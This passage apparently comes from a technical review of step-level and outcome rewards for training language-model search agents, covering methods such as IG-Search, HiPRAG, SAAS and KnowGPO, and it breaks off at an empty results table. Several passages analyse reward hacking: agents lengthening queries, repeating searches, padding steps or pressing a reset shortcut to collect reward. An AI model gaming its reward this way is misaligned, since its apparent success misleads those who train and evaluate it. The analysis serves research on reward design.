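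The lower threshold removes misleading scores on questions that the model can already answer. For example, when the question was what year the Eiffel Tower was completed, a good search scored −0.24, apparently because the passage also mentioned 1887, which made the model slightly less sure of 1889.

Reducing negative values has the largest effect. When Liang and colleagues left penalties at full strength, the agent searched less and less, and average exact match for a three-billion-parameter base model fell from 43.0% to 39.1%, below the 40.3% it reached without any reward for information gain. The result is a little surprising, because the adjustment applies only to the words of the query, which the agent writes after it has decided to search. Penalties for bad queries evidently also made the agent less likely to search.

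With these adjustments, the rewards no longer telescope. If the same reduction applied to the detour above, the penalty for the fall to 0.10 would shrink from 0.693 to 0.069, and the three searches would earn 3.109 in total. That is 0.624 more than the agent would earn by reaching the same probability without the detour. Comparing with random documents can also reward a search that adds nothing. Suppose the agent repeats a search and the probability stays at 0.60, but random documents would have distracted the model and lowered it to 0.30. The repeated search then earns ln 2, or 0.693.

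Liang and colleagues intend some of this change in what the training favours. They write that the reduced penalties make it optimal to search, and to search well, rather than to avoid searching. TIPS, by contrast, is designed to keep what the training favours unchanged.

The agent searched more when a question needed more steps, averaging 1.3 searches on one-step questions and 2.4 on multi-hop questions. An agent trained with Shi and colleagues' method, on which IG-Search builds, averaged 2.0 and 2.3. A second search on a one-step question gained only 0.24 on average, so most such searches probably fell below the threshold and received no reward.

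### OASES: scoring an interim answer

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OASES*, object that the probability of the reference answer may not match what the model would write. They have the model write an interim answer after each search, using only the information gathered so far, and grade it the same way as the final answer. A search earns α times the change in this grade. If the grade is 0 before the first search, 0 after it and 1 after the second, the first search earns nothing and the second earns α.

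These rewards also telescope, so they sum to α times the change from the first grade to the last. OASES does not set the potential to zero at the end, but this matters less than it does for IGPO. The last interim answer draws on the same evidence as the final one, so their grades should usually match, and the extra reward mostly counts the final answer a second time. An agent earns nothing for finding useful evidence unless it also gets closer to a right answer, so OASES, like an outcome-only reward, may give no credit for the first step of a multi-hop question.

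Zhang and colleagues also train the model on its interim answers, so the potential changes during training. IGPO's potential changes too, because it uses the current model's probabilities. This conflicts with the third condition less than it may seem to, because the model stays fixed while the program scores a batch of attempts, so the rewards within each attempt still telescope. Over the whole of training, however, the agent faces a series of slightly different rewards. OASES beat strong reinforcement learning baselines on five multi-hop question sets.

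### Learning faster, or searching for its own sake

A step-level reward may only help the agent learn sooner that searching leads to right answers. A reward that meets the conditions of the theorem does only this, because it doesn't change how worthwhile searching is. Other step-level rewards may make searching worthwhile in itself, so that an agent would earn more reward by continuing to search even when it had nothing to gain from further information.

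A flat bonus for each search can reward an agent for searching more even when the extra searches make a right answer less likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and every search earns 0.1. Two extra searches add 0.2, so the agent gains from them as long as they lower its chance of a right answer by less than 20 percentage points. Under TIPS, the same two searches would add to the reward only if they made the right answer more likely. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, the flat bonus cut the average from 37.3% to 29.5%. They do not report how often that agent searched, so instability in training may also explain the drop.

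Experiments with simpler agents show more directly how this can go wrong. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) opens with agents that learned to press an easy reset and stopped solving their task, as first reported in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026). Each agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. It also has three artificial "needs", numbers that can rise over time and fall when the agent sees something new, picks up an object or opens a door. Every reduction in the needs earns a reward.

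For comparison, Metoyer trained some agents with a constant bonus for each such event instead. In all 20 runs, the agents picked up objects over and over, about 297 times per episode, and collected a total of 77 in bonuses. Solving the task pays at most 1. Under that reward, picking up the key is plainly worth doing for its own sake. (With the same training settings and no bonus, agents did not learn the task either, so the bonus did not distract them from something they would otherwise have mastered.)

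The reward for reducing needs is much safer in theory, because it telescopes and an agent can never collect more than 0.75 per episode from it. But when agents had an extra action that set all needs to zero, they solved the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without that action.

The reset is a less clear example than the constant bonus. Metoyer calculated the returns on 200 layouts and showed that solving the task was still the best policy. When needs grew at the slower rate, the agents pressed the reset on only 6% to 10% of steps, fewer than the 14% expected from random actions, so it is too strong to say they learned to press it. They mostly failed to learn the task, as Metoyer's earlier paper also concludes.

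Even so, the reset did change the best policy a little. The reward is the plain difference in potential, but training discounts later rewards by 1% per step, so an early drop in needs counts for more than the later rise that cancels it. The potential also doesn't return to zero at the end. These two facts each break a condition of the theorem, and the best policy presses the reset once or twice per episode before solving the task. In a simplified version of the grid, these presses were worth at most 0.048. A penalty of 0.1 per press was enough for agents to solve the task in all 20 runs.

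Metoyer's later paper tests whether an automatic search for a good reward avoids the problem. The search tried 240 candidate rewards and kept those that best helped agents learn two tasks. When agents training with one of the selected rewards could also use a free reset that was unavailable during the search, their average success rate over the course of training fell from 82.9% to 13.6%, below the 28.6% that agents reached with no extra reward. Selecting a reward because it helps with a task therefore doesn't protect against a shortcut that was absent during selection.

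The agent could also exploit IG-Search's reward if it were not divided by query length. When Liang and colleagues removed this division from the finished method, each additional word in a successful query increased the reward. The agent began to write abnormally long queries, and its average fell from 43.0% to 40.8%.

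## HiPRAG: rewarding the choice to search or not to search

StepSearch, IGPO and TIPS score the searches an agent makes, but not its decisions to rely on memory instead. An agent over-searches when it looks up something it already knows, and under-searches when it relies on memory for something it doesn't know. An outcome-only reward doesn't penalize over-searching, and it penalizes under-searching only when it makes the final answer wrong.

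In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured both mistakes in seven-billion-parameter agents. They had each agent try to answer its own queries from memory and the preceding text. Search-R1 could have answered 27.7% of its queries this way, and R1-Searcher 20.2%. Yet of the steps the agents took without searching, 34% of Search-R1's and 63% of R1-Searcher's contained an error.

*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked over-searching while an agent trained with an outcome-only reward. By step 50, almost every attempt included a search. The formula for S predicts this shift when searching usually helps. The share of searches made after the agent already had enough evidence kept rising, to about half.

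### Judging each step

Wu, Zhang and colleagues, who also wrote *Search Wisely*, next tried to reward the decision whether to search. Their paper *HiPRAG* (2025), which appeared at ICLR in 2026, first changes the template. Search-R1's transcripts mix the conclusion from one search with plans for the next. HiPRAG's template instead makes the agent write separate steps, each with some reasoning, a conclusion and, if the agent searches, a query and its results.

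If a step contains a search, the program asks the model the search query as a question, without access to a search engine. GPT-4.1 mini then compares the model's reply with the conclusion the agent reached after searching. If they match, the step counts as over-search. If a step contains no search, GPT-5 mini checks the step's facts and logic, and an error counts as under-search. In every other step, the choice to search or not counts as correct.

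Both tests depend on whether the agent's memory turns out to be right, which the agent can't be sure of when it decides whether to search. A lucky guess from memory therefore passes, while a sensible check of a half-remembered fact fails if the memory was correct. The over-search test also doesn't account for whether the agent needed the information or had already looked it up, so the repeated retrieval seen in IGPO's agents could pass.

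Wu and colleagues compare two agents on a question asking for the birthplace of the performer of "Slow Down (Lacy J. Dalton Song)". The agent trained without HiPRAG's bonus ignored the name in brackets. It searched twice for the performer, then looked up the birthplaces of Bobby Valentino, Douwe Bob and Selena Gomez, who all have songs with that title. Wu and colleagues call all five searches unnecessary, but they describe the memory test as catching only the one about Gomez. The HiPRAG agent took the performer's name from the question and searched once.

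### The reward

HiPRAG's reward for an attempt is

R = A·(1 − λ_f) + λ_f·F + λ_p·A·F·(N_corr/N).

A is 1 if the final answer is right, and F is 1 if the format is correct; each is 0 otherwise. N is the number of steps, and N_corr is the number of well-judged steps. In the main experiments, λ_f is 0.2 and λ_p is 0.4.

Wu and colleagues illustrate their format with a question about the chief executive and last closing share price of the company that makes the graphics chip in the latest PlayStation. The table applies the reward's tests to the attempt in their example, assuming the model already knows the console and the chief executive.

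| Step | What the agent does | Result of the test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for the latest PlayStation | Model answers "PlayStation 5" unaided | Over-search |
| 2 | Recalls that AMD makes the chip | Correct | Well judged |
| 3 | Searches for AMD's chief executive | Model answers "Lisa Su" unaided | Over-search |
| 4 | Searches for AMD's closing price | Model cannot answer unaided | Well judged |

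The final answer and format are both correct, so the reward is 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.4·(2/4) = 1.2. If the agent had correctly recalled the console and the chief executive, the reward would have been 1.4. If it had wrongly recalled in the second step that Nvidia makes the chip, and so answered incorrectly, the reward would have been 0.2.

The bonus requires the correct format because the program cannot split a badly formatted attempt into steps. It also requires a right answer, because an agent could otherwise collect the bonus for a few safe decisions that don't produce one. A right answer in the correct format earns at least 1 even if the agent misjudges every step. However, a well-judged search in a failed attempt earns nothing.

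HiPRAG judges individual steps but rewards the attempt as a whole, so its bonus is not quite a step-level reward. In the example, the two needless searches get the same bonus as the search for the share price, and the agent can learn the difference only by comparing attempts. The bonus also depends on the proportion of good steps, which an agent could raise by padding. Two more trivially correct steps from memory would bring the example to four good steps out of six, and the reward to about 1.27. Wu and colleagues describe the opposite problem. With λ_p at 0.6, accuracy fell, which they attribute to short, conservative plans.

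### Rates before and after

The next table compares agents trained with and without the bonus, using the same format and algorithm. Accuracy is the percentage of answers that contain the reference answer, a looser standard than exact match. The over-search rate is the percentage of search steps where the search was unnecessary, and the under-search rate is the percentage of steps without a search that needed one. All figures cover seven question sets.

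| Model and algorithm | Accuracy | Over-search | Under-search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B base, PPO | 60.3 → 65.4 | 3.8 → 3.2 | 44.0 → 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B instruct, PPO | 59.3 → 64.1 | 6.1 → 4.9 | 47.5 → 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B instruct, GRPO | 58.5 → 64.4 | 8.4 → 4.1 | 52.1 → 33.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B instruct, PPO | 56.4 → 64.8 | 7.3 → 6.0 | 57.6 → 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B instruct, PPO | 53.3 → 64.5 | 7.6 → 6.2 | 33.9 → 29.0 |
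| Qwen2.5 7B instruct, GRPO | 61.2 → 67.2 | 5.2 → 2.3 | 43.3 → 32.6 |

The paper's abstract reports that over-searching fell from more than 27% to 2.3%. This comparison is misleading because the 27% comes from *Search Wisely*, which tested a different agent and let it see the preceding text as well as the query. On HiPRAG's own test, the matching baseline was 5.2%.

Accuracy rose by between 5 and 11 points, and less over-searching does not seem to be the reason. When Wu and colleagues trained the three-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model with PPO to avoid over-searching only, accuracy was 58.8%, slightly below the baseline, and under-searching rose to 52.7%. Training against under-searching only gave 63.3% and cut under-searching to 16.9%, far below the full method's 38.1%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from discouraging false recollections. (The over-search rates in the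 paper for the over-search-only agent are identical to the full method's on all seven question sets, which looks like a copying error.)

The under-search rates are also unsteady. For the seven-billion-parameter PPO agent, the rate fell from 40.3% to 20.0% on HotpotQA but rose from 33.4% to 57.1% on Natural Questions. Swings of this size suggest that these agents took few steps without searching, so a few errors could change the rate substantially.

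Wu and colleagues checked the detectors by hand on 200 attempts. The over-search detector was right 98.3% of the time and the under-search detector 95.6%. If only about 5% of searches are needless, a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 95% of the time, so the first figure is less impressive than it looks. The under-search figure is more informative because errors are common in the steps it covers. Training with weaker judges, four-billion-parameter open models, lowered accuracy only slightly, from 64.1% to 63.4%, but raised under-searching from 38.1% to 42.4%.

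### SAAS: trying each question without a search engine

HiPRAG checks whether the model could have answered a particular query without searching, while SAAS, Tang and colleagues' method, checks this for the whole question. For every training question, the SAAS agent makes four attempts with the search engine disabled and four with it enabled, and the results determine the penalty for each search.

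| Results of the eight attempts | Change in reward for a right answer after N searches |
|---|---|
| At least two right without search | −0.05·N |
| None right without search, at least one right with it | −0.05·(N − N_min) |
| Anything else | None |

N_min is the fewest searches in any correct attempt with search enabled. If the agent never succeeds without searching, and its correct attempts use two, three and five searches, those attempts earn rewards of 1, 0.95 and 0.85. Wrong answers carry no search penalty. A lucky guess after a single search can set N_min too low for the other attempts.

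The method repeats these comparisons during training because the set of questions the agent can answer without searching changes. In one of Tang and colleagues' runs, the share of such questions rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. When they fixed the categories in advance using the untrained model, accuracy for the three-billion-parameter agent fell from 45.8% to 42.8%. SAAS also trains with only the ordinary reward for answers until accuracy stops improving, and then adds the penalty. Without this first stage, accuracy fell to 40.9%.

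The table compares SAAS with GRPO using only the answer's F1 score as the reward. A language model graded the answers, so the accuracy figures are not comparable with HiPRAG's. The last column covers only questions the agent could answer from memory, and gives the percentage on which it searched anyway.

| Model | Accuracy, GRPO → SAAS | Searches per question | Searched despite knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
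| Qwen2.5 3B | 46.5 → 45.8 | 2.26 → 1.13 | 100 → 60.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 53.6 → 52.8 | 2.21 → 1.25 | 100 → 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.2 → 48.7 | 2.94 → 0.97 | 100 → 45.9 |

SAAS cuts searches by 43% to 67% and loses about a point of accuracy, which is a good trade if searches are expensive. On benchmarks whose questions need several searches, the seven-billion-parameter agent lost 4.0 points on HotpotQA, 3.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.7 on MuSiQue, although Tang and colleagues write that SAAS maintains accuracy.

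Tang and colleagues also tested a seven-billion-parameter HiPRAG agent. It searched on every question it could answer from memory, and 19.5% of its searches were needless. They say they follow HiPRAG's definition of a needless search, but the HiPRAG paper reports 2.3% or 6.2% for this size, depending on the algorithm. The two papers' results also differ on whether HiPRAG reduces searching. At three billion parameters, Wu and colleagues report 1.75 searches per question for HiPRAG and 2.45 for Search-R1, while Tang and colleagues report 1.89 for HiPRAG and 1.47 for Search-R1. Over-search rates are therefore best compared within a single paper.

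### Why a flat penalty suppresses needed searches

A simpler reward would subtract the same small penalty for every search. On hard questions, though, GRPO would then discourage searching even when it raises the chance of a right answer by more than the penalty, which in theory should make it worthwhile. Suppose each search carries a penalty of 0.05 and all five attempts at a question fail, two without searching and three after two searches each. The rewards are 0, 0, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, so the advantages are +1.22 for answering at once and −0.82 for searching. A penalty of 0.001 would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

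The penalty therefore discourages searching most reliably on questions the agent cannot yet answer, including many where it most needs to search. If the agent stops searching altogether, S falls to zero and the reward for right answers cannot make it start again. HiPRAG and SAAS avoid this particular problem by judging searches only in successful attempts.

When Tang and colleagues tried a fixed penalty, accuracy fell below that of outcome-only training, and training collapsed around step 250. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, saw a similar failure with OTC-PO, a method that gives a correct attempt more reward the closer its number of tool calls is to the lowest among correct attempts in the group. A 27-billion-parameter model trained this way ended up making 0.01 calls per attempt, though smaller models did not collapse.

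Asking a model to make fewer tool calls can have the same effect without any training. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) told models that tools were expensive and that they should use them sparingly. For a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy fell by 17 points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones for each call saved per task. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model lost almost no accuracy.

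Ye and colleagues' own method, CARE-PO, sets a price for each task. Before training, a language model reduces a known successful attempt to its essential steps, and their number becomes the task's budget, B. A right answer then earns

1 + 0.5·tanh(γ·(1 − u)),

where u is the number of calls divided by B, plus the share of the needed evidence that the agent never found, and γ sets how steep the price is. Repeated calls count twice. The reward for a right answer stays between 0.5 and 1.5, and a failed attempt always earns less than 0.5. On GAIA, a set of long tasks that require tools, a nine-billion-parameter model went from 8.3 calls per question to 3.4 while its success rate barely changed (40.2% to 39.8%). On 2WikiMultiHopQA, however, the same setting cut its success rate from 75.8% to 63.2%. Even a price fitted to each training task can remove needed searches when the agent meets other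 questions.

### What over-searching can mean

An agent may be acting sensibly when it searches for something it already knows. It cannot be certain that its memory is right, so when searches carry no penalty, searching is worthwhile if it corrects errors often enough, even if most searches prove needless. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that this caution helps on some questions. On HotpotQA, the seven-billion-parameter GRPO agent made about two more searches per question than the SAAS agent and scored four points higher. On TriviaQA, it made 1.7 more searches per question but did no better.

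Extra searching out of caution can also stop helping. In their study of over-searching, Xie and colleagues raised the limit on searches for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven, and the model became steadily worse at declining to answer unanswerable questions.

Over-searching could instead be drift. An outcome-only reward does not penalize searches that leave the answer unchanged, so their number can vary randomly over training. Drift alone should raise the number in some runs and lower it in others, so the steady rise that Tang and colleagues saw is a little surprising. A third possibility is that the model learned to keep searching on questions where another search often helped, and does the same on questions where it doesn't.

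One way to look for uncertainty directly is to use a classifier like the one Sun and colleagues trained. It predicts, from a model's internal activations before the model writes anything, whether the model would fail a task without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that did not, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Yet the models called tools even when they did not need them. The Llama model, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Sun and colleagues conclude that models know when they need a tool but fail to act on that knowledge. This conclusion may be too strong, since a classifier can pick up information that the model never uses. Still, if a search agent kept searching when such a classifier predicted with high confidence that the agent knew the answer, caution would be a poor explanation for the extra searches.

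A more direct measurement would stop an agent just before each query and continue the attempt many times, allowing that search in half of the continuations and blocking it in the rest. The difference in accuracy would measure how much the search helped. If the agent is cautious, the average difference should be positive, and the agent should search less where its memory is more reliable. If the difference is zero, drift and habit remain possible explanations. Repeating the training from several random starting points, with different mixes of one-step and multi-hop questions, would help to separate them. Drift should make search counts vary between runs in no consistent direction. A habit should be stronger in every run that trained on more multi-hop questions, and it should appear even on one-step questions that the agent can answer from memory.

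## A controlled comparison of outcome and step-level rewards

StepSearch, IGPO and TIPS each beat outcome-only training in their developers' own tests, but those tests used different training questions, search engines and scoring rules. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (May 2026), Zhao, Ding and colleagues removed most of these differences by retraining four methods (Search-R1, GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO) on the same 9,000 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, with the same code and document collection.

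### The four methods

Search-R1 gives every word in an attempt the same advantage, while IGPO adds a reward for each search that makes the right answer more probable. GiGPO and Tree-GRPO use only the reward for the final answer, but they compare attempts at individual steps to decide which steps deserve credit. Zhao and colleagues classify both, along with IGPO, as process reward methods. Only IGPO rewards the searches themselves, so the study tests one step-level reward and two finer ways of assigning credit.

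Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) introduced GiGPO in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, designing it for tasks in which agents often return to the same situation. In a simulated online shop, for example, an agent may reach the same page of results in several attempts. In one attempt it clicks on the right item, while in another it moves to the next page and never finds it. GiGPO groups the actions taken on that page, gives each a step-level advantage based on how its attempt turned out, and adds this to the attempt's ordinary advantage. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, GiGPO raised a seven-billion-parameter model's success rate from 77.6% to about 90%. Search agents rarely see exactly the same text twice, so Zhao and colleagues group steps whose text is similar.

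GiGPO also discounts the final reward for each step that remains before the end. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and two attempts at the question about "Revenge" have both just found Empire Distribution. Both go on to answer correctly, one after one more search and the other after three. The next search is worth 0.9 in the shorter attempt and 0.9³, or 0.729, in the longer one. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these values into step-level advantages of +1 and −1, and a discount factor of 0.99 would give the same advantages. GiGPO therefore favours shorter successful attempts even though its reward includes no penalty for searching.

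*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced Tree-GRPO, which creates comparable steps instead of looking for them. It picks a random point in a finished attempt and has the agent continue from there again. The two attempts share an opening, so any difference in their results must come from what happened after the branch. Each attempt gets one advantage relative to its own tree and another relative to all attempts at the question. The advantages within a tree add up to zero, so they largely cancel over the shared opening and mostly affect the later steps. Because openings are reused, six branching attempts take about as much computation as four separate ones.

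### Accuracy in five settings

Zhao and colleagues tested the agents on up to 1,000 questions from each of the three training datasets and PopQA, plus the 125 questions in Bamboogle. The agents answered every question four times, with a limit of four turns. Some agents called the search engine in the structured format that Qwen models learn before any search training, and others used Search-R1's tags. The base model could not reliably produce the Qwen format, which left five settings. The table gives average exact match, in percent.

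| Model and format | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, native | 49.49 | 47.23 | 49.12 | 44.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B instruct, native | 45.20 | 44.58 | 33.77 | 41.81 |
| Qwen3 8B, tags | 42.40 | 45.44 | 42.87 | 44.87 |
| Qwen2.5 7B instruct, tags | 39.60 | 41.21 | 38.13 | 41.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base, tags | 45.52 | 43.54 | 29.70 | 40.53 |

Outcome-only training had the highest average in three of the five settings, but it came third in one and last in the other. Some of the gaps are tiny, such as its 0.37-point lead over IGPO in the first row.

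One of outcome-only training's two losses depended on the batch size, the number of questions in each round of training. It lost for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with tags at the table's batch size of 32, but came first with batches of 64 and 128, scoring 44.93% and 44.87%. For Qwen3 8B with the native format, it was ahead at all five batch sizes, from 32 to 512. Zhao and colleagues report one score for each setting, and they gave the methods different learning rates to keep training from collapsing, so small gaps mean little. Still, the results are good evidence that finer credit brings no reliable gain on questions of this kind.

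The format made a larger difference than most changes of method. Under outcome-only training, Qwen3 8B scored about seven points lower with tags than with the native format. Zhao and colleagues think the native format works better because it matches the models' earlier training. The native format may also let the agent search more, because its tool accepts a list of queries in one call, while the tag format takes only one query. In a later comparison, *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), the program runs only the first query in each call so every method gets the same amount of retrieval per call.

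IGPO's results varied most. On the base model it averaged 29.70% and made one search per question. It had the highest score of the four methods on PopQA (43.27%), where most questions need one step, but it scored 6.90% on MuSiQue, against 25.20% for outcome-only training. The agent had evidently learned to search once and then answer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a base model follows its context too poorly for the probability of the right answer to measure progress, so the search reward was mostly noise. IGPO's normalisation may also have contributed, since it penalises a second search that adds less than the group's average.

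Tree-GRPO's low scores are harder to reconcile with Ji and colleagues' tests, in which it beat GRPO at every model size. It raised the average on multi-hop questions from 31.8% to 36.8% for three-billion-parameter models and from 36.4% to 37.8% for seven-billion-parameter models. Ji and colleagues trained their ordinary GRPO agents on four attempts per question, while Zhao and colleagues used eight. Branching helps most when attempts are scarce. With two attempts, it raised the smaller model's average from 14.9% to 31.6%, but with sixteen the gain was at most 3.4 points. The extra attempts can explain a smaller advantage, but not why Tree-GRPO fell almost five points behind on Qwen3 8B.

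### How the agents searched

To see how training had changed the searches, Zhao and colleagues ran the four Qwen3 8B agents on 2,000 further questions with known gold documents. Before each search, they gave the agent's history to the same model without search training and asked it to write the next query. They compared the documents that the two queries retrieved. Recall is the percentage of gold documents found, and repetition is the percentage overlap with documents from earlier searches. The untrained model's figure is given first.

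| Method | Searches per question | Recall | Repetition | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 2.00 | 41.73 → 37.23 | 7.87 → 4.20 | 63.98 |
| GiGPO | 1.67 | 40.00 → 49.58 | 7.64 → 10.48 | 63.50 |
| IGPO | 3.00 | 43.62 → 43.09 | 36.02 → 40.15 | 66.08 |
| Tree-GRPO | 2.05 | 42.55 → 39.76 | 8.66 → 26.51 | 59.50 |

Outcome-only training made the agent's queries more varied but worse at finding gold documents. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which doesn't favour any particular way of searching, so the agent's strategy develops from whatever leads to right answers. The drop in recall counts slightly against the idea that an outcome-only reward teaches an agent to write good queries. The agent may have improved at other things, such as reading passages or knowing when to answer. It may also have found the answer in documents that annotators had not listed as gold.

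GiGPO improved recall by almost ten points while making the fewest searches. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low number of searches to the discount, which gives more credit to actions near the end of an attempt. They also see a trade-off across the four methods, in which agents make up for weaker queries by searching more and have less reason to continue when each query finds more.

Zhao and colleagues attribute IGPO's over-searching to the reward it attaches to every search. When the final answer is wrong, the information gain determines the direction of training and pushes the agent to search more than it needs to. The agent's queries showed 40.15% repetition, but the untrained model's showed almost as much (36.02%) when given the same history. So most of the repetition came from searching a third time at all, when there was little new left to find. Tree-GRPO's queries, however, repeated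 three times as much as the untrained model's. Zhao and colleagues attribute its moderate number of searches to the way it compares branches, which neither penalises extra turns much nor rewards each search, but this doesn't explain the repetition.

The extra searching did not hurt IGPO's accuracy, which was the highest of the four on these questions. But it does seem to be a fixed routine, since the agent averaged 3.00 searches on the main test questions whether the limit was 4, 8, 16 or 32 turns. No agent in the study averaged more than 3.00 searches under a four-turn limit, presumably because the last turn was for the answer. If so, the IGPO agent had searched as often as it could on nearly every training question, including one-step questions, and did not search more when it had more turns.

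The reward does not fully explain this routine of searching a fixed number of times. IGPO agents trained with larger batches made only about 1.5 searches per question, while an outcome-only agent, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model trained with batches of 64, averaged 2.98. An agent can therefore learn the routine under either kind of reward, and may not learn it in another run with the same reward.

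Zhao and colleagues also trained an outcome-only agent with a limit of eight turns, and it averaged 4.00 searches when tested with the same limit. When they cut the limit to four, its accuracy fell from 44.29% to 20.97%. The prompt does not mention a limit, so the agent probably ran out of turns before it could answer.

### Questions whose evidence was missing

Most of these systems search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Zhao and colleagues found that this copy lacks 295,331 of the gold documents for HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. It lacks the evidence needed to answer 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions.

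During training, the Search-R1 model correctly answered 1,697 of the 3,321 questions whose gold evidence no query could have found at least once each. Zhao and colleagues think it mostly guessed from memory, though some passages outside the annotators' list may also have contained the answer. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that are all wrong or all right, and on 831 of the 1,697 questions every attempt was right. The other 866 had both right and wrong attempts, so training reinforced every query in the right ones, even though those queries could not have found the gold evidence. The other three methods had between 698 and 890 such mixed groups each.

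Zhao and colleagues repaired the corpus by adding the missing documents. The next table shows average exact match for Qwen3 8B, tested with the repaired corpus, after training under three conditions. The last row gives a range because they trained the model under that condition once with each corpus.

| Training condition | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions, original corpus | 43.69 | 44.11 | 43.70 | 42.57 |
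| All questions, repaired corpus | 49.49 | 47.23 | 49.12 | 44.63 |
| Only questions answerable in both | 45.8–46.1 | 45.8–46.0 | 46.8–47.9 | 44.0–44.9 |

The repair added between 2.1 and 5.8 points, and outcome-only training gained the most. When Zhao and colleagues removed the unanswerable questions, the choice of corpus changed scores by about a point at most, which suggests those questions were the cause. The flaw also hid differences between methods. With the original corpus in both training and testing, all four methods scored between 35.76% and 36.86%, and outcome-only training came third.

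Zhao and colleagues conclude that the corpus matters more than the training method. This is roughly right for Qwen3 8B with the native format, where repairing the corpus raises scores by up to 5.8 points and the best and worst methods differ by 4.9 points on the repaired corpus. They did not repeat the corpus test on the Qwen2.5 base model, where outcome-only training and IGPO differed by almost 16 points.

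The last row also complicates the case for outcome-only rewards, because IGPO had the best average with either corpus when the methods trained on 5,679 questions instead of 9,000. The lead is only one or two points, but it would make sense if a reward for each search helps more when there are fewer questions to learn from.

### ReasonRAG: step-level preferences from a stronger model

A year earlier, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, had come to the opposite conclusion. Their paper, which appeared at NeurIPS 2025, describes ReasonRAG, a method that prepares its step-level training data in advance. GPT-4o worked through 9,000 questions, trying several possible next steps at each point. The program scored a partial attempt by how well its continuations turned out:

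Q = (1/k) Σ_i v_i·α^(n_i),

where v_i is the correctness of continuation i, n_i is its number of steps, k is the number of continuations, and α is at most 1. If α is 0.9 and two continuations answer correctly after three and five steps, the score is (0.729 + 0.590)/2, or about 0.66. A lower α penalises long attempts more. To save computation, a language model judged newly added steps against the reference answer instead of completing each attempt.

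Zhang and colleagues used these scores to build 13,289 pairs, each with a better and a worse next step from the same point. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better step more probable relative to the worse one. Only about a quarter of the data concerns queries, while 32% concerns picking evidence out of the passages and 43% concerns giving the answer.

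ReasonRAG averaged 34.4% exact match over five question sets after training on about 5,000 questions. Search-R1 averaged 32.8% after training on 90,000 questions, by Zhang and colleagues' count. But they used a published Search-R1 model instead of retraining it for this comparison, and tested it with a different search engine and an enlarged corpus. ReasonRAG had also trained on questions from three of the five test sets, compared with only one for Search-R1.

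Their second comparison is fairer, because it applies outcome-only training to the same questions.

| Training | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| None | 22.0 |
| Imitating the preferred steps | 23.9 |
| Outcome-only, 5,000 questions | 21.3 |
| Outcome-only, 10,000 questions | 32.0 |
| Step-level preferences, 5,000 questions | 34.5 |

On this evidence, training with step-level preferences takes less than half as many questions as training with outcome-only rewards. The evidence is weakened by the outcome-only score with 5,000 questions, which is lower than the score with no training. Jin and colleagues' smaller model learned to search stably from as few as 100 questions, so something other than a shortage of questions probably caused the low score in Zhang and colleagues' run. Their outcome-only agent trained on 10,000 questions is a more reasonable baseline, and it came within 2.5 points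 of ReasonRAG.

The comparison also changes more than the reward. ReasonRAG learned from steps written by GPT-4o, a much stronger model, while the outcome-only agents had to find good steps themselves. Imitation alone added less than two points, so the contrast between better and worse steps mattered. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of judging each step from that of having GPT-4o write them.

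### KnowGPO: comparing agents that know the same facts

The newest evidence for step-level rewards comes from Chen, Lu and colleagues in *KnowGPO* (October 2026). They trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with live web search, on questions that take around ten turns rather than two or three.

Before training, a language model lists the facts needed to answer each question. For the question about "Revenge", the facts would be that Empire Distribution released the single and that the company is based in San Francisco. After every search, another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, checks which facts the agent has found. Each search earns one point per new fact, and the program compares its score only with those of searches by agents that already had the same facts. The program then weights the attempt's ordinary advantage by 0.7 and the step-level advantage by 0.3.

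Unlike StepSearch, KnowGPO rewards a fact regardless of which document it comes from, so an agent can take an unexpected route without losing reward. It still needs a list of facts for every question, and at least one successful attempt to fill in the names. The checking model agreed with human annotators on 94.7% of judgments.

Grouping steps by the facts found also addresses a weakness of GiGPO, which groups them by the similarity of the retrieved text. When Chen and colleagues tried GiGPO's approach on 55,571 steps from their agent's attempts, only 51.8% of steps shared a group with another step, compared with 97.8% when they grouped by facts found. Grouping by text can also put together attempts that have made different amounts of progress. In one case, two attempts had retrieved nearly identical text, but one had found none of the twelve necessary facts and the other had found eight.

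The next table gives accuracy, in percent, on four sets of difficult research questions. All the agents started from the same model, already trained on about 8,100 example searches, and all the reinforcement learning used the same 649 questions.

| Method | Xbench-2505 | Xbench-2510 | BrowseComp-ZH | GAIA | Average |
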